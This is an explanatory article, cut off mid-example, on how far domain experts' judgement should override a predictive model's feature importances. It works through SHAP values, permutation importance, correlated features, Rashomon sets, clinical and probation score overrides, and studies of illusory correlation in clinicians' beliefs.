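# How far experts' domain judgement should override a model's feature importances

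## What is a feature importance, and what does it mean to override one?

A predictive model estimates the chance of an outcome, such as a heart attack or a re-arrest, from recorded facts about a case. Each fact is a feature, such as a patient's age or a defendant's number of prior arrests. A feature importance is a number that measures how much the model relies on one feature, and analysts can compute it even for models too complex to read directly. A doctor who sees these numbers may think the model relies on the wrong laboratory test. A probation officer may accept the features but think the model is wrong about one man on her caseload. Their domain judgement, which is what they believe from training and experience independently of the model, conflicts with a calculation from data, and somebody has to decide which should prevail.

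*Cardiovascular disease detection* describes a case that the developers of a heart-risk model showed to cardiologists from two Saudi hospitals. The model rated a 62-year-old patient with moderate symptoms at high risk of a major heart attack. Its explanation attributed about 38% of the elevated score to C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood (4.1 mg/L in this patient), 19% to more than ten years of type 2 diabetes, and 18% to a family history of early heart disease. The cardiologists found this valuable, but a colleague might have objected that C-reactive protein also rises with any infected tooth and should not be at the top of the list. According to *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation*, clinicians want a report of the most influential features partly so that they can compare it with their own clinical reasoning.

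### A model small enough to work by hand

Take a model with only the patient's three leading features. The figures from here on are invented, apart from the C-reactive protein reading.

risk (%) = 0.7 + 3 × C-reactive protein (mg/L) + 0.5 × years of diabetes + 4 × family history (1 if yes, 0 if no)

The patient has a reading of 4.1, twelve years of diabetes and a family history, so the predicted risk is 23%. The multipliers 3, 0.5 and 4 are coefficients. A coefficient is the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same, and its sign shows whether the prediction rises or falls. In logistic regression, a common method in medicine, coefficients apply to the logarithm of the odds, and researchers often convert them into odds ratios. As *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) explains, a ratio above 1 means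 a positive association with the outcome and a ratio below 1 means a negative one.

A large coefficient does not make a feature important. Family history has the largest one here, but as a yes-or-no feature it can move the prediction by four points at most, while C-reactive protein moves it by fifteen between readings of 1 and 6. Analysts therefore standardise coefficients, putting all features on a common scale, before they compare them. Models that combine many decision trees have no coefficients. Their software usually scores each feature by adding up how much it helps to separate the sick from the well wherever a tree splits the patients on it. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, caution that such a score does not show the direction of a feature's effect, the threshold at which the feature starts to matter, or how it combines with others.

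### Permutation importance

A measure that works for any model compares its errors before and after an analyst scrambles one feature. Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, a type of tree model. In the form that Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give, the permutation importance of feature *j* is

$$PI_j = E[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))] - E[L(Y, f(X))]$$

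Here *f* is the model, *Y* is the true outcome, and *L* is the loss, which can be any measure of how wrong a prediction is. *E* is the average over all cases. The tilde marks the shuffled feature, and *X* with the subscript −*j* is all the other features, which are left unchanged. A feature's importance is the extra error that results from giving every case another case's value for that feature.

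Shuffling might give the 62-year-old a C-reactive protein of 1.1, which would lower the predicted risk from 23% to 14%. If the hospital classes everyone above 20% as high risk and the patient later has a heart attack, shuffling has turned a correct classification into a wrong one. The analyst then shuffles one feature at a time across 1,000 patients with known outcomes. Before any shuffling, the model misclassifies 200 of them. The count rises to 240 with C-reactive protein shuffled, 224 with diabetes and 210 with family history. The three permutation importances are therefore 0.040, 0.024 and 0.010, and C-reactive protein ranks highest.

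Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two losses instead of subtracting them and call the result model reliance. A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the loss, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The three features here would score 1.20, 1.12 and 1.05.

### SHAP values

Permutation importance is global: it describes the model's reliance on a feature over all cases. The bars that the imaginary cardiologist objected to are local, since they break down one patient's prediction. They are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over from a rule in game theory for sharing out a joint result among several players. The SHAP value of feature *j* is

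$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)]$$

Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any subset of *F* that excludes *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction given only the features in *S*. The estimate starts at the average prediction and changes as the patient's features are revealed one at a time. Because the change from each feature can depend on the order, the formula averages it over all possible orders. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

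If a model's prediction is a weighted sum of independent features, the order in which features are added to the SHAP calculation doesn't matter. Each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the patient's value minus the average value for that feature.

| Feature | Coefficient | Patient | Average patient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | 3 | 4.1 | 2.1 | +6 points |
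| Years of diabetes | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | +4 points |
| Family history | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | +3 points |

The average predicted risk is 10%. Adding this patient's SHAP values of 6, 4 and 3 percentage points gives a predicted risk of 23%. SHAP values always add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.

The order in which features are added matters when they interact. Suppose that the model also contains a joint term for inflammation and long-standing diabetes, which adds 6 points for this patient when both are known and averages zero when only one is known. The prediction is now 29%. The three features can be added in six orders. In three of them, C-reactive protein comes before diabetes and adds 6 points. In the other three, it comes after diabetes and adds 12, because the joint term now contributes too. Its SHAP value is the average, 9. Calculated the same way, diabetes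 gets 7 and family history keeps its 3, and the three values sum to the 19 points that separate this patient from the average.

A feature's local importance changes from patient to patient. *Using the National Trauma Data Bank (NTDB) and machine learning* describes an injured man who was fully conscious and had fairly normal heart and breathing rates. The model still predicted that he would die, because his low blood pressure and his age counted for more. For another patient, youth and consciousness outweighed abnormal vital signs in the same model.

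To rank features globally, analysts drop the minus signs from SHAP values and average over all cases, a formula set out in *midr* (2025). If they kept the signs, values of +6 for one patient and −6 for another would cancel, and a feature that moves both predictions substantially would appear to do nothing. The average doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In *Predicting 1-Year Renal Outcomes in Patients with Diabetic Kidney Disease*, a measure of kidney filtration came first with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.19, ahead of crescent-shaped changes in the kidney tissue at 0.15. A separate plot showed that lower filtration meant higher risk.

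Permutation importance measures prediction error, so calculating it requires the true outcomes, whereas SHAP values, as Lundberg and Lee define them, require only the model's predictions. This difference matters to anyone contesting these measures, because a model that predicts badly can still produce large SHAP values. Neither measure shows that a feature causes the outcome.

### Validated scores and the AUC

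Validation assesses whether a model's predictions are good. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, define it as establishing that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those who supplied its data. A validated score, in this sense, is a prediction rule whose accuracy someone has checked on cases not used to build it. The strictest check is an external test, which uses data from another place or period.

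Testing a model on its own training data overstates its accuracy. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly built a model of death after injury from samples of different sizes, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. On the full data of about 20,000 patients, the model's accuracy was 0.815 on the scale that the next paragraph explains. Models built from small samples and tested on those same samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to almost 1. Collins and colleagues also object to using the word "validated" as a seal of approval, since a model can do poorly in a validation study, or do well in one hospital and badly in another.

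The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients who had heart attacks scored 23 and 12, and three who did not scored 14, 9 and 5. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, failing only on 12 and 14, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, reached 0.91 in an external test on 894 women. They point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then seem to need extensive surgery. This is because the AUC measures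 only ordering. Whether 23 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 23% actually have the outcome is a separate property, called calibration.

### Three things to disagree about

The cardiologist objects that C-reactive protein should not matter so much in the model's ranking, but what "matter" means should be clear before anyone acts on the objection. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) lists several senses in which a feature can be relevant: it may be associated with the outcome, add information that the other features lack, improve the predictions, change what the fitted model computes, or cause the outcome. If the cardiologist means that inflammation does not cause heart attacks, a permutation importance of 0.040 does not contradict that claim.

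Even if the disagreement is real, overriding the ranking may not change any predictions. If the cardiologist just disbelieves the chart, the patient's score is still 23%. To change the predictions, someone has to change the model's specification, which is harder than it sounds. *Talking Back* (2025) suggests letting users drag the bars of a SHAP chart to the lengths they think right, but leaves open how the model should learn from the result. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) also treats this as an unsolved problem, because an explanation computed after the fact has no direct connection to the model's inner workings. In the small model, halving the coefficient of C-reactive protein lowers the patient's predicted risk to about 17%, but it also lowers the average prediction from 10% to just under 7%. If one patient in ten really does have a heart attack,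 the model now underestimates risk on average until someone refits it.

Experts may dispute the direction or shape of a feature's effect, which no importance ranking shows. If the coefficient of family history were −4 instead of +4, its mean absolute SHAP value would be the same, but the model would treat heart disease in the family as protective. Fisher and colleagues mention one possible sign that a model has a feature's direction backwards, which is that scrambling the feature can reduce the error, so that model reliance drops below 1. The shape can be wrong even when the direction is right. The small model adds three points for each extra mg/L without limit, so it would predict a heart-attack risk of more than 180% for a patient with pneumonia and a reading of 60. A clinician who asks for a ceiling is plainly right. Overriding a direction or shape changes the model's specification, for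 instance through a monotone constraint, which lets a feature push the prediction one way only. The change affects every patient whose score depends on that feature.

The cardiologist may instead accept the model but reject its score for one patient. Perhaps the patient had a dental abscess when the laboratory drew the blood, which the formula doesn't take into account (the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken-leg" cases are extreme examples of this). The cardiologist then moves the patient out of the high-risk group. This changes one decision but not the model, so the next patient with the same three values will also score 23%.

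In the literature on risk scores, "override" refers to this last act, in which a practitioner replaces a score's classification or recommendation with another. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) describes it as a feature of the tools that lets assessors alter a predetermined risk level. In the United States, federal probation officers use a score called the PCRA, which turns 15 predictors into a total of 0 to 18 points and four risk levels. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes two kinds of override, both of which a supervisor must approve. Policy overrides apply to classes of people named in a standing rule, among them sex offenders and people with severe mental illness. Discretionary overrides rest on the officer's own judgement and require a written justification.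 Only discretionary overrides test an individual's judgement of a case, because a policy override is in effect an extra feature that the agency adds after the score.

Some overrides that look like disputes over a score are about the threshold for acting on it. A doctor can believe the 23% and still advise against treatment, because the line between high and low risk depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues explain, the commonly recommended threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Other overrides are disputes over ranking, made one case at a time. Cohen and colleagues found that officers often justified discretionary overrides with drug problems, employment or criminal history, all of which the PCRA already counts.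 An officer who raises a man's risk level because of his drug use may know something about his habit that the score misses, or may think the PCRA gives drug use too few points.

### Knowing the features and judging the cases

Most of the evidence on overriding concerns scores and bears only indirectly on rankings. A person can rank features well and predict badly, or the reverse. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) gives an example of three features whose true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a person who believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. This person has the direction of every feature and the ranking right, but predicts best when the first feature, the most informative of the three, is hidden. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, using the first one at the wrong weight adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 to the squared error, while ignoring it adds only 0.3² =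 0.09.

Someone can also be wrong about which feature carries the information and still predict almost perfectly. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, one feature equals the outcome and another is a slightly noisy copy of the first. The copy adds nothing once the original is known, so giving it all the credit is a mistake, but it predicts the outcome nearly as well as the original.

If officers' overrides make a score less accurate, the officers judged those cases worse than the score did, but they might still have been able to tell its designers that one feature moved the score in the wrong direction. Likewise, a doctor who judges individual patients well might explain poorly what drives their risk. The outcomes of overrides are stronger evidence of how well a practitioner judges features when the written reason for an override is a feature the score already contains. In that case the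 practitioner has in effect proposed a new weight for the feature, and the outcomes provide some test of that weight.

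## Why can a correct importance ranking still mislead about the world?

Experts who object to a ranking usually have in mind something beyond the trained model, such as how a disease works or why people reoffend. A ranking can therefore be calculated correctly and still not answer their objection. Correlated features cause much of the difficulty, because hospitals and courts tend to record the same fact in several ways.

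### Features that overlap

Suppose a hospital predicts a complication of surgery from age and three near-identical blood tests of kidney function. All four features are on a standardised scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model (invented, like its figures) is

risk score = 0.4 × age + 0.2 × test A + 0.2 × test B + 0.2 × test C

The importance chart puts age first at 0.4, followed by kidney tests A, B and C at 0.2 each. But the three tests rise together when a patient's kidneys get worse, so one unit of kidney trouble adds 0.6 to the score, while one unit of age adds 0.4. A kidney specialist who objected that kidney function matters more than age would be right about the patients, even though every bar on the chart has the correct length. If the hospital stopped recording tests B and C and refitted the model, test A's importance would rise to 0.6 and it would rank first,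 although the patients had not changed.

Adding up the bars for the three kidney tests corrects a SHAP ranking here, because the tests always push the prediction in the same direction, but adding up their scores doesn't correct a permutation importance ranking. If the loss is squared error and the model describes the patients correctly, shuffling a standardised feature with coefficient *b* raises the loss by 2*b*². Age scores 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 and each kidney test scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, so the three tests sum to 0.24, which is still less than age. To get the combined score for kidney function, 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, the analyst has to shuffle the tests as a block, giving each patient all three results of some other patient.

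Two models can make identical predictions and have different rankings. Suppose tests A and B always give the same value. Model 1 computes 0.6 × A, and model 2 computes 0.3 × A + 0.3 × B. The models score each patient identically, so outcome data from such patients could not be used to choose between them.

| Measure | Model 1: test A | Model 1: test B | Model 2: test A | Model 2: test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
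| SHAP, interventional | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Permutation importance | 0.72 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Permutation importance, conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two SHAP rows differ in how the software fills in features it treats as unknown. Interventional SHAP uses values from other patients and ignores correlation, so it runs the model on combinations that no patient has, such as a high test A with a low test B. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the known features. It gives both models the same ranking, but it also assigns importance to test B in model 1, which does not use test B.

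The last row scrambles a feature only among cases that match on all the others, an idea that Fisher and colleagues develop. Their example is a model that predicts promotion from age and accumulated wealth, where an analyst might want to know how much the model relies on information that only wealth provides. Patients who match on test B also match on test A, so scrambling test A changes nothing and its importance is zero. In the hospital's model, all three kidney tests would score zero and only age would have any importance. That is the right result for a manager who wants to know whether any one test adds information that the others don't, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether kidneys matter.

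### Equally accurate models with different features

Exact duplicates are rare, but statisticians have long known that quite different models can fit the same data almost equally well. They call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues turn it into a measurement. They take a reference model and collect every model of a given type whose expected loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than a small amount ε. This collection is the Rashomon set, *R*(ε). Model class reliance is the range of model reliance (*MR*, the ratio of scrambled to unscrambled loss) within it:

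$$\left[\min_{f \in R(\epsilon)} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\epsilon)} MR(f)\right]$$

They applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk of reoffending that American courts have used. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they looked for models that could reproduce the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, and set ε at 10% of the loss they had estimated by cross-validation. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, so a model that ignored both could do about as well as one whose loss rose by 56% when those two variables were scrambled. For age, number of priors and whether the current charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61.

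These ranges do not overlap, so the second group of features outranks race and sex in every qualifying model. The margin is thin, since the 95% confidence intervals (1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96) do overlap. Extending the result to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that at least one qualifying model relies on these features as heavily as COMPAS does.

The bottom of the range matters most to an expert who wants a feature to count for less. If it is 1, some model that doesn't rely on the feature predicts nearly as well, and the developers can accept the objection with little loss of accuracy. If it is well above 1, every good model of that type relies substantially on the feature, and the expert's view conflicts with the data. A single model's ranking cannot distinguish these situations. In the COMPAS analysis, the reference model's reliance on race and sex was 1.09, but that figure alone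 doesn't show how much higher or lower the reliance could be in other models that predict nearly as well.

### First-mover bias

Chance can determine which of several equally good models an analyst explains. Gradient boosting, a common method for tabular data, builds decision trees one after another and fits each tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), this gives an advantage to whichever of several correlated features the software happens to use first. Say the first tree splits on the radius of a tumour's cell nuclei. That split removes part of the signal that radius shares with perimeter, so both features are less useful to later trees. But radius keeps a slight advantage, and over hundreds of trees it accumulates most of the importance. Perimeter would have ranked higher if the first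 tree had split on it instead.

The algebra that Caraker and colleagues give for first-mover bias is weaker than their description of it. They let feature A drive the outcome, give feature B a correlation of ρ with A, and take one boosting step of size η on A. The remaining error is (1 − η)A plus noise. A second step on A would gain (1 − η)², and a step on B would gain ρ²(1 − η)², so A is better by a factor of 1/ρ², or 1.23 when ρ is 0.9. But A was better by the same factor before the first step, because it drives the outcome. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that when the outcome depends equally on both features, this simplified boosting alternates between them and no advantage builds up. They attribute the effect in real software to details that the algebra omits, such as threshold splits, deeper trees and the random subset of features available to each tree, so the case for first-mover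 bias depends on their experiments.

In the main experiment, they generated 5,000 cases with 50 features in ten groups of five, and made the outcome depend equally on the features within each group. They repeated the procedure 50 times with fresh data and measured how well the SHAP rankings agreed across runs, using the average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. Their method, DASH, trains 200 models, keeps the accurate ones, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values.

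| What the analyst explains | Agreement, features uncorrelated | Agreement, correlation 0.9 | Agreement, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of 30 models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One very large model (about 15,000 trees) | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average of 30 models with different random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

The very large model, with the longest sequence of trees, has the least repeatable rankings, as the hypothesis predicts. However, first-mover bias cannot explain the whole gap. The model's rankings are also the least repeatable when the features are uncorrelated and there is no shared credit to divide, and it predicts less accurately than the others. A separate test by Caraker and colleagues gives more direct evidence. As they added trees to a single model, the credit within a correlated group became steadily more concentrated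 on one feature. The concentration stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independent models and averaged.

The differences in the table are small, but those on real data can be very large. One dataset describes breast tumours by 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs of these have correlations above 0.9. When only the random seeds changed, agreement between rankings from the best single model was just 0.376. Averaging over seeds raised it to 0.862, and DASH raised it to 0.925. On California house prices, where the features are less correlated, a single model reached 0.969 and DASH did not improve on this by a statistically significant amount. If a pathologist disputes the order of radius and perimeter in one boosted model, that order may well be a result of the random seed.

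In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalise the point by proving that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If two equally good models use features *j* and *k* in opposite orders, a faithful and complete ranking must differ between them, so it is not stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, the researchers found unstable attributions in 68%. They give the example of a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining could change which of the two the lender names as the main reason for refusing a loan, which it must give by American law. In the worst case, which requires interchangeable features, the order is a coin flip. The theorem gives no reason to doubt a large gap in importance that persists across retrained models.

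### Different measures, different rankings

An analyst can also get different rankings from the same model by changing the importance measure. In the kidney example, the three tests together outrank age by summed SHAP values but not by summed permutation importances. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about such conflicts, and 84% reported encountering them in their daily work.

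Many conflicts arise because the measures define importance differently. LIME, a popular alternative to SHAP, makes small changes to one case's features and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Suppose a heart-risk model's predicted risk rises with C-reactive protein up to 3 mg/L and then stays level. For the 62-year-old with a reading of 4.1, small changes to the reading don't affect the predicted risk, so LIME would give the protein roughly zero importance. SHAP would give it a positive share, because the average patient's lower reading goes with a lower risk. A cardiologist with one definition in mind could call the other result wrong.

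Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, tested LIME and SHAP on models that predict whether a drilling prospect contains oil or gas. The features were seismic signs that human interpreters had graded. For each feature, they calculated a necessity score and a sufficiency score. Necessity is how often changing that feature alone changes the model's classification. Sufficiency is how often setting the feature to its value in a reference case is enough to produce that case's classification. Features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher sometimes scored lower on necessity or sufficiency. A geologist who calls a sign unimportant may mean that the conclusion would be the same without it, which is a claim about necessity.

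*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more closely. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right about the world. Two methods can both assign all the importance to test A even when test B is its duplicate.

### Formal criticisms of SHAP

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that SHAP's definition is itself at fault. One of their examples has two yes-or-no features and these predictions:

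| | *x*₂ = 0 | *x*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has both features equal to 1, and the prediction is 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected prediction is 3/4 before anything is known, 1 given only *x*₁, 5/4 given only *x*₂, and 1 given both. With two possible orders, the SHAP values are

SHAP value of *x*₁ = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0

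SHAP value of *x*₂ = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4

When *x*₁ is 1, the prediction is 1 whatever the value of *x*₂. An expert who knew the model would therefore name *x*₁ as the reason for the prediction, but SHAP assigns all the importance to *x*₂. The score for *x*₁ is zero because adding it first raises the expected prediction by a quarter and adding it second lowers it by a quarter, so the two effects cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues give further examples with continuous models, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no features.

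Their remedy still averages over orders, but it gives a set of features a value of 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule *x*₁ gets 1 and *x*₂ gets 0. On real datasets, they scored the overlap between the top five features under the two definitions from 0 to 1. The average ranged from 0.84 for a small decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the small trees. Low overlap also shows only that the definitions differ. SHAP divides up the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, and *x*₂ does contribute to that gap when it comes first in an order.

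Under some conditions, SHAP behaves as a domain expert would expect. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) study a variant that replaces missing features with fixed baseline values. They prove that a feature's share cannot be negative if its value never lowers the output compared with its baseline, regardless of the other features' values. In a model that scores the tone of financial text, replacing a neutral sentence with one about strong earnings raised the score by 0.98, and the word "strong" received 0.95 of that. The guarantee does not cover *x*₁ in the example above, because the direction of its effect depends on *x*₂. It covers any feature under a monotone constraint, so an expert who persuades the developers to impose one also makes the sign of this variant's shares more trustworthy.

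*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. It applies to methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. A prediction's attributions must add up to its difference from a baseline, and the attributions for the sum of two models must equal the sum of their separate attributions. For moderately rich types of model, including neural networks, such methods may do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, for example whether it depends on a spurious feature. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task first, because running the model repeatedly on altered inputs may then work better than a complex attribution method. For example, a cardiologist who wants to know whether a lower protein reading would change a patient's score can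 enter the lower reading and run the model again.

### Prediction and causation

Suppose that a ranking is stable and that every measure agrees on it. It still describes prediction, and experts' objections are often about causes. Fisher and colleagues work out when the two coincide. Let *T* be a treatment that patients either receive or don't, *C* their other recorded characteristics, and *Y* the outcome. *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the outcomes that a patient would have with and without treatment. *CATE*(*C*) is the average effect among patients with characteristics *C*. For a model *f*₀ that gives the true average outcome for every combination of *T* and *C*, and with squared error as the loss,

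$$MR(f_0) = 1 + \frac{Var(T)}{E[Var(Y \mid T, C)]} \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \left\{ E(Y_1 - Y_0 \mid T = t)^2 + Var(CATE(C) \mid T = t) \right\}$$

The formula requires *C* to contain every confounder, and every kind of patient to have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Researchers using clinical or criminal records rarely have any assurance that *C* contains every confounder.

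Even where both conditions hold, reliance is a poor guide to the size of an effect, because it also depends on how common the treatment is. Suppose a drug lowers every patient's severity score by exactly one point, and the unexplained variance is 1. If half the patients receive the drug, *Var*(*T*) is 0.25 and the model's reliance on it is 1.5. If 98% receive it, reliance is 1.04. If everybody does, reliance is 1, which means the drug appears to have no importance even though it works as well as before. When a doctor objects that an essential treatment ranks last, the reason may be that good care gives it to nearly every patient. Conversely, a treatment with an average effect of zero can rank high if it helps some patients and harms others.

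When a confounder is missing, a model can rely on a feature in a way that would mislead anyone who acted on it. The standard example is a pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective because asthmatic patients had received more intensive care. Fisher and colleagues point out a different problem in criminal justice, where courts and researchers measure reoffending by arrests or convictions. If arrest rates for different groups do not reflect how much crime they commit, the bias affects both the outcome and features such as prior convictions. The high rank of prior convictions could then be correct for predicting arrest but not for predicting crime.

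A feature with no effect on the outcome can gain credit through its correlation with a cause. Caraker and colleagues tested this with an outcome that depended on one feature and a second, inert feature correlated with it at 0.9. DASH, which makes rankings more repeatable, gave the inert feature 8.9% of the credit, compared with 6.8% in the best single model. At a correlation of 0.95, the inert feature's share under DASH was 17.3%.

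### What defenders of importance measures reply

Defenders of rankings can accept most of these results and still recommend ranking, provided that analysts change what they rank. One proposal is to rank groups of correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions once they contain one group of correlated features, and that attribution to groups avoids this. In the hospital's model, grouping the kidney tests turns a ranking that the specialist would reject into one that she would accept. But someone has to choose the groups, and correlations alone are not enough to choose them well. A specialist can help because she knows whether two tests measure the same organ or merely move together in this hospital's patients. However, an analyst can also push a favoured concern up the ranking by including more features in its group.

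Averaging feature importances over many models, as DASH does, is a good answer to the complaint that the order of two features is arbitrary. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging 25 or more models reduces reversals to below 1%, and they recommend reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. However, the average no longer describes the model in use. If the deployed model relies on test A and ignores test B, and the laboratory starts to report faulty results for test A, patients' scores will be wrong even though the averaged ranking shows the two tests as equals. It therefore makes sense to use averaging as Caraker and colleagues suggest for regulated industries, as an offline audit of a single model that stays in service.

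The most widely applicable reply is that an importance measure is sound as long as its users know what it measures. Fisher and colleagues prefer the term "model reliance" to "importance" for this reason. The reply leaves the expert to turn "that feature shouldn't be so high" into a claim that somebody can check. The table lists common versions of this complaint.

| The expert's objection | Can an importance ranking answer it? | What to check |
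|---|---|---|
| "The model leans too heavily on this feature." | Yes, for the model in use | Permutation importance, with close correlates shuffled together |
| "Kidney function matters more than age." | Only if the analyst groups the kidney tests | Importance of the tests as a block |
| "Perimeter should rank above radius." | Not from one model | Whether the order survives retraining with new random seeds |
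| "A good model could do without this feature." | Not from one model | The range of reliance among equally accurate models |
| "This test adds nothing to the others." | Only with a conditional measure | Importance when scrambled among matching cases, or accuracy after refitting without the test |
| "The model has the effect backwards." | No | Predictions as the feature's value changes |
| "A lower reading would not change this patient's score." | No | The model's prediction with the lower reading entered |
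| "This feature doesn't cause the outcome." | No | A randomised trial, or an analysis that accounts for confounders |
| "This patient has a condition that the model doesn't record." | No | The patient's own facts, and outcomes in similar cases |

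## How reliable are experts' beliefs about which features matter?

An expert's objection to a feature ranking deserves more weight if experts usually know which features matter. People can know this and still predict badly, so the more useful studies measure experts' beliefs about features separately from their predictive accuracy. These studies compare the beliefs with data, or with how the same experts use the features when judging cases.

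### Seeing links in random data

In the 1960s, many clinical psychologists asked patients to draw people and inferred personality traits from the drawings. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *Illusory Correlation*, describe a 1967 study in which Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. The clinicians largely agreed with one another. Among them, 91% said that atypical eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. The manuals for the test listed similar links, although many earlier studies had tested for them and found none.

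The Chapmans then showed drawings to undergraduates. Each drawing came with two statements about the person who drew it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or that he was worried about how manly he was. The statements came from six symptoms the clinicians had mentioned, and the Chapmans assigned them to the drawings at random, so there were no real links between the symptoms and what was drawn. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians, including between atypical eyes and suspiciousness and between broad shoulders and worry about manliness.

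The students must have brought these associations with them. Suspicious people supposedly have wide-open eyes, so a link between suspicion and eyes seems right before anyone has looked at a case. The clinicians' beliefs matched those of laypeople, which suggests that practice had taught them little about the drawings. Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters when laypeople would make the same guess.

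Loren Chapman called this illusory correlation. The term covers reported links that don't exist, are weaker than reported, or run in the opposite direction. In 1969, the Chapmans found the same pattern with the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in inkblots. Most clinicians said that certain responses, such as seeing feminine clothing, indicated homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Students reported the same signs after viewing material in which the Chapmans had set the correlation to zero. In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, King and Koehler (2000) applied the method to handwriting analysis by randomly pairing handwriting samples with invented personality profiles. Watts and colleagues count their results as a replication.

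Training does not necessarily help. Dowling and Graham (1976), whose experiment Watts and colleagues also describe, paired the scale names of a standard personality questionnaire with statements about behaviour, such as "often complains about his health". No statement appeared more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates who had only a brief introduction reported false links for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for nine. One course is much less training than a clinical career provides. The course may also have taught the graduates links that hold for real patients, and someone who correctly believes in a link could still see it in material designed not to contain it. The evidence against the drawing signs is stronger because studies of real patients had also failed to support them.

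One cause of illusory correlation is that people remember the cases that fit. Suppose a clinician has seen 200 patients (the figures are invented):

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Drew atypical eyes | 20 | 20 |
| Drew ordinary eyes | 80 | 80 |

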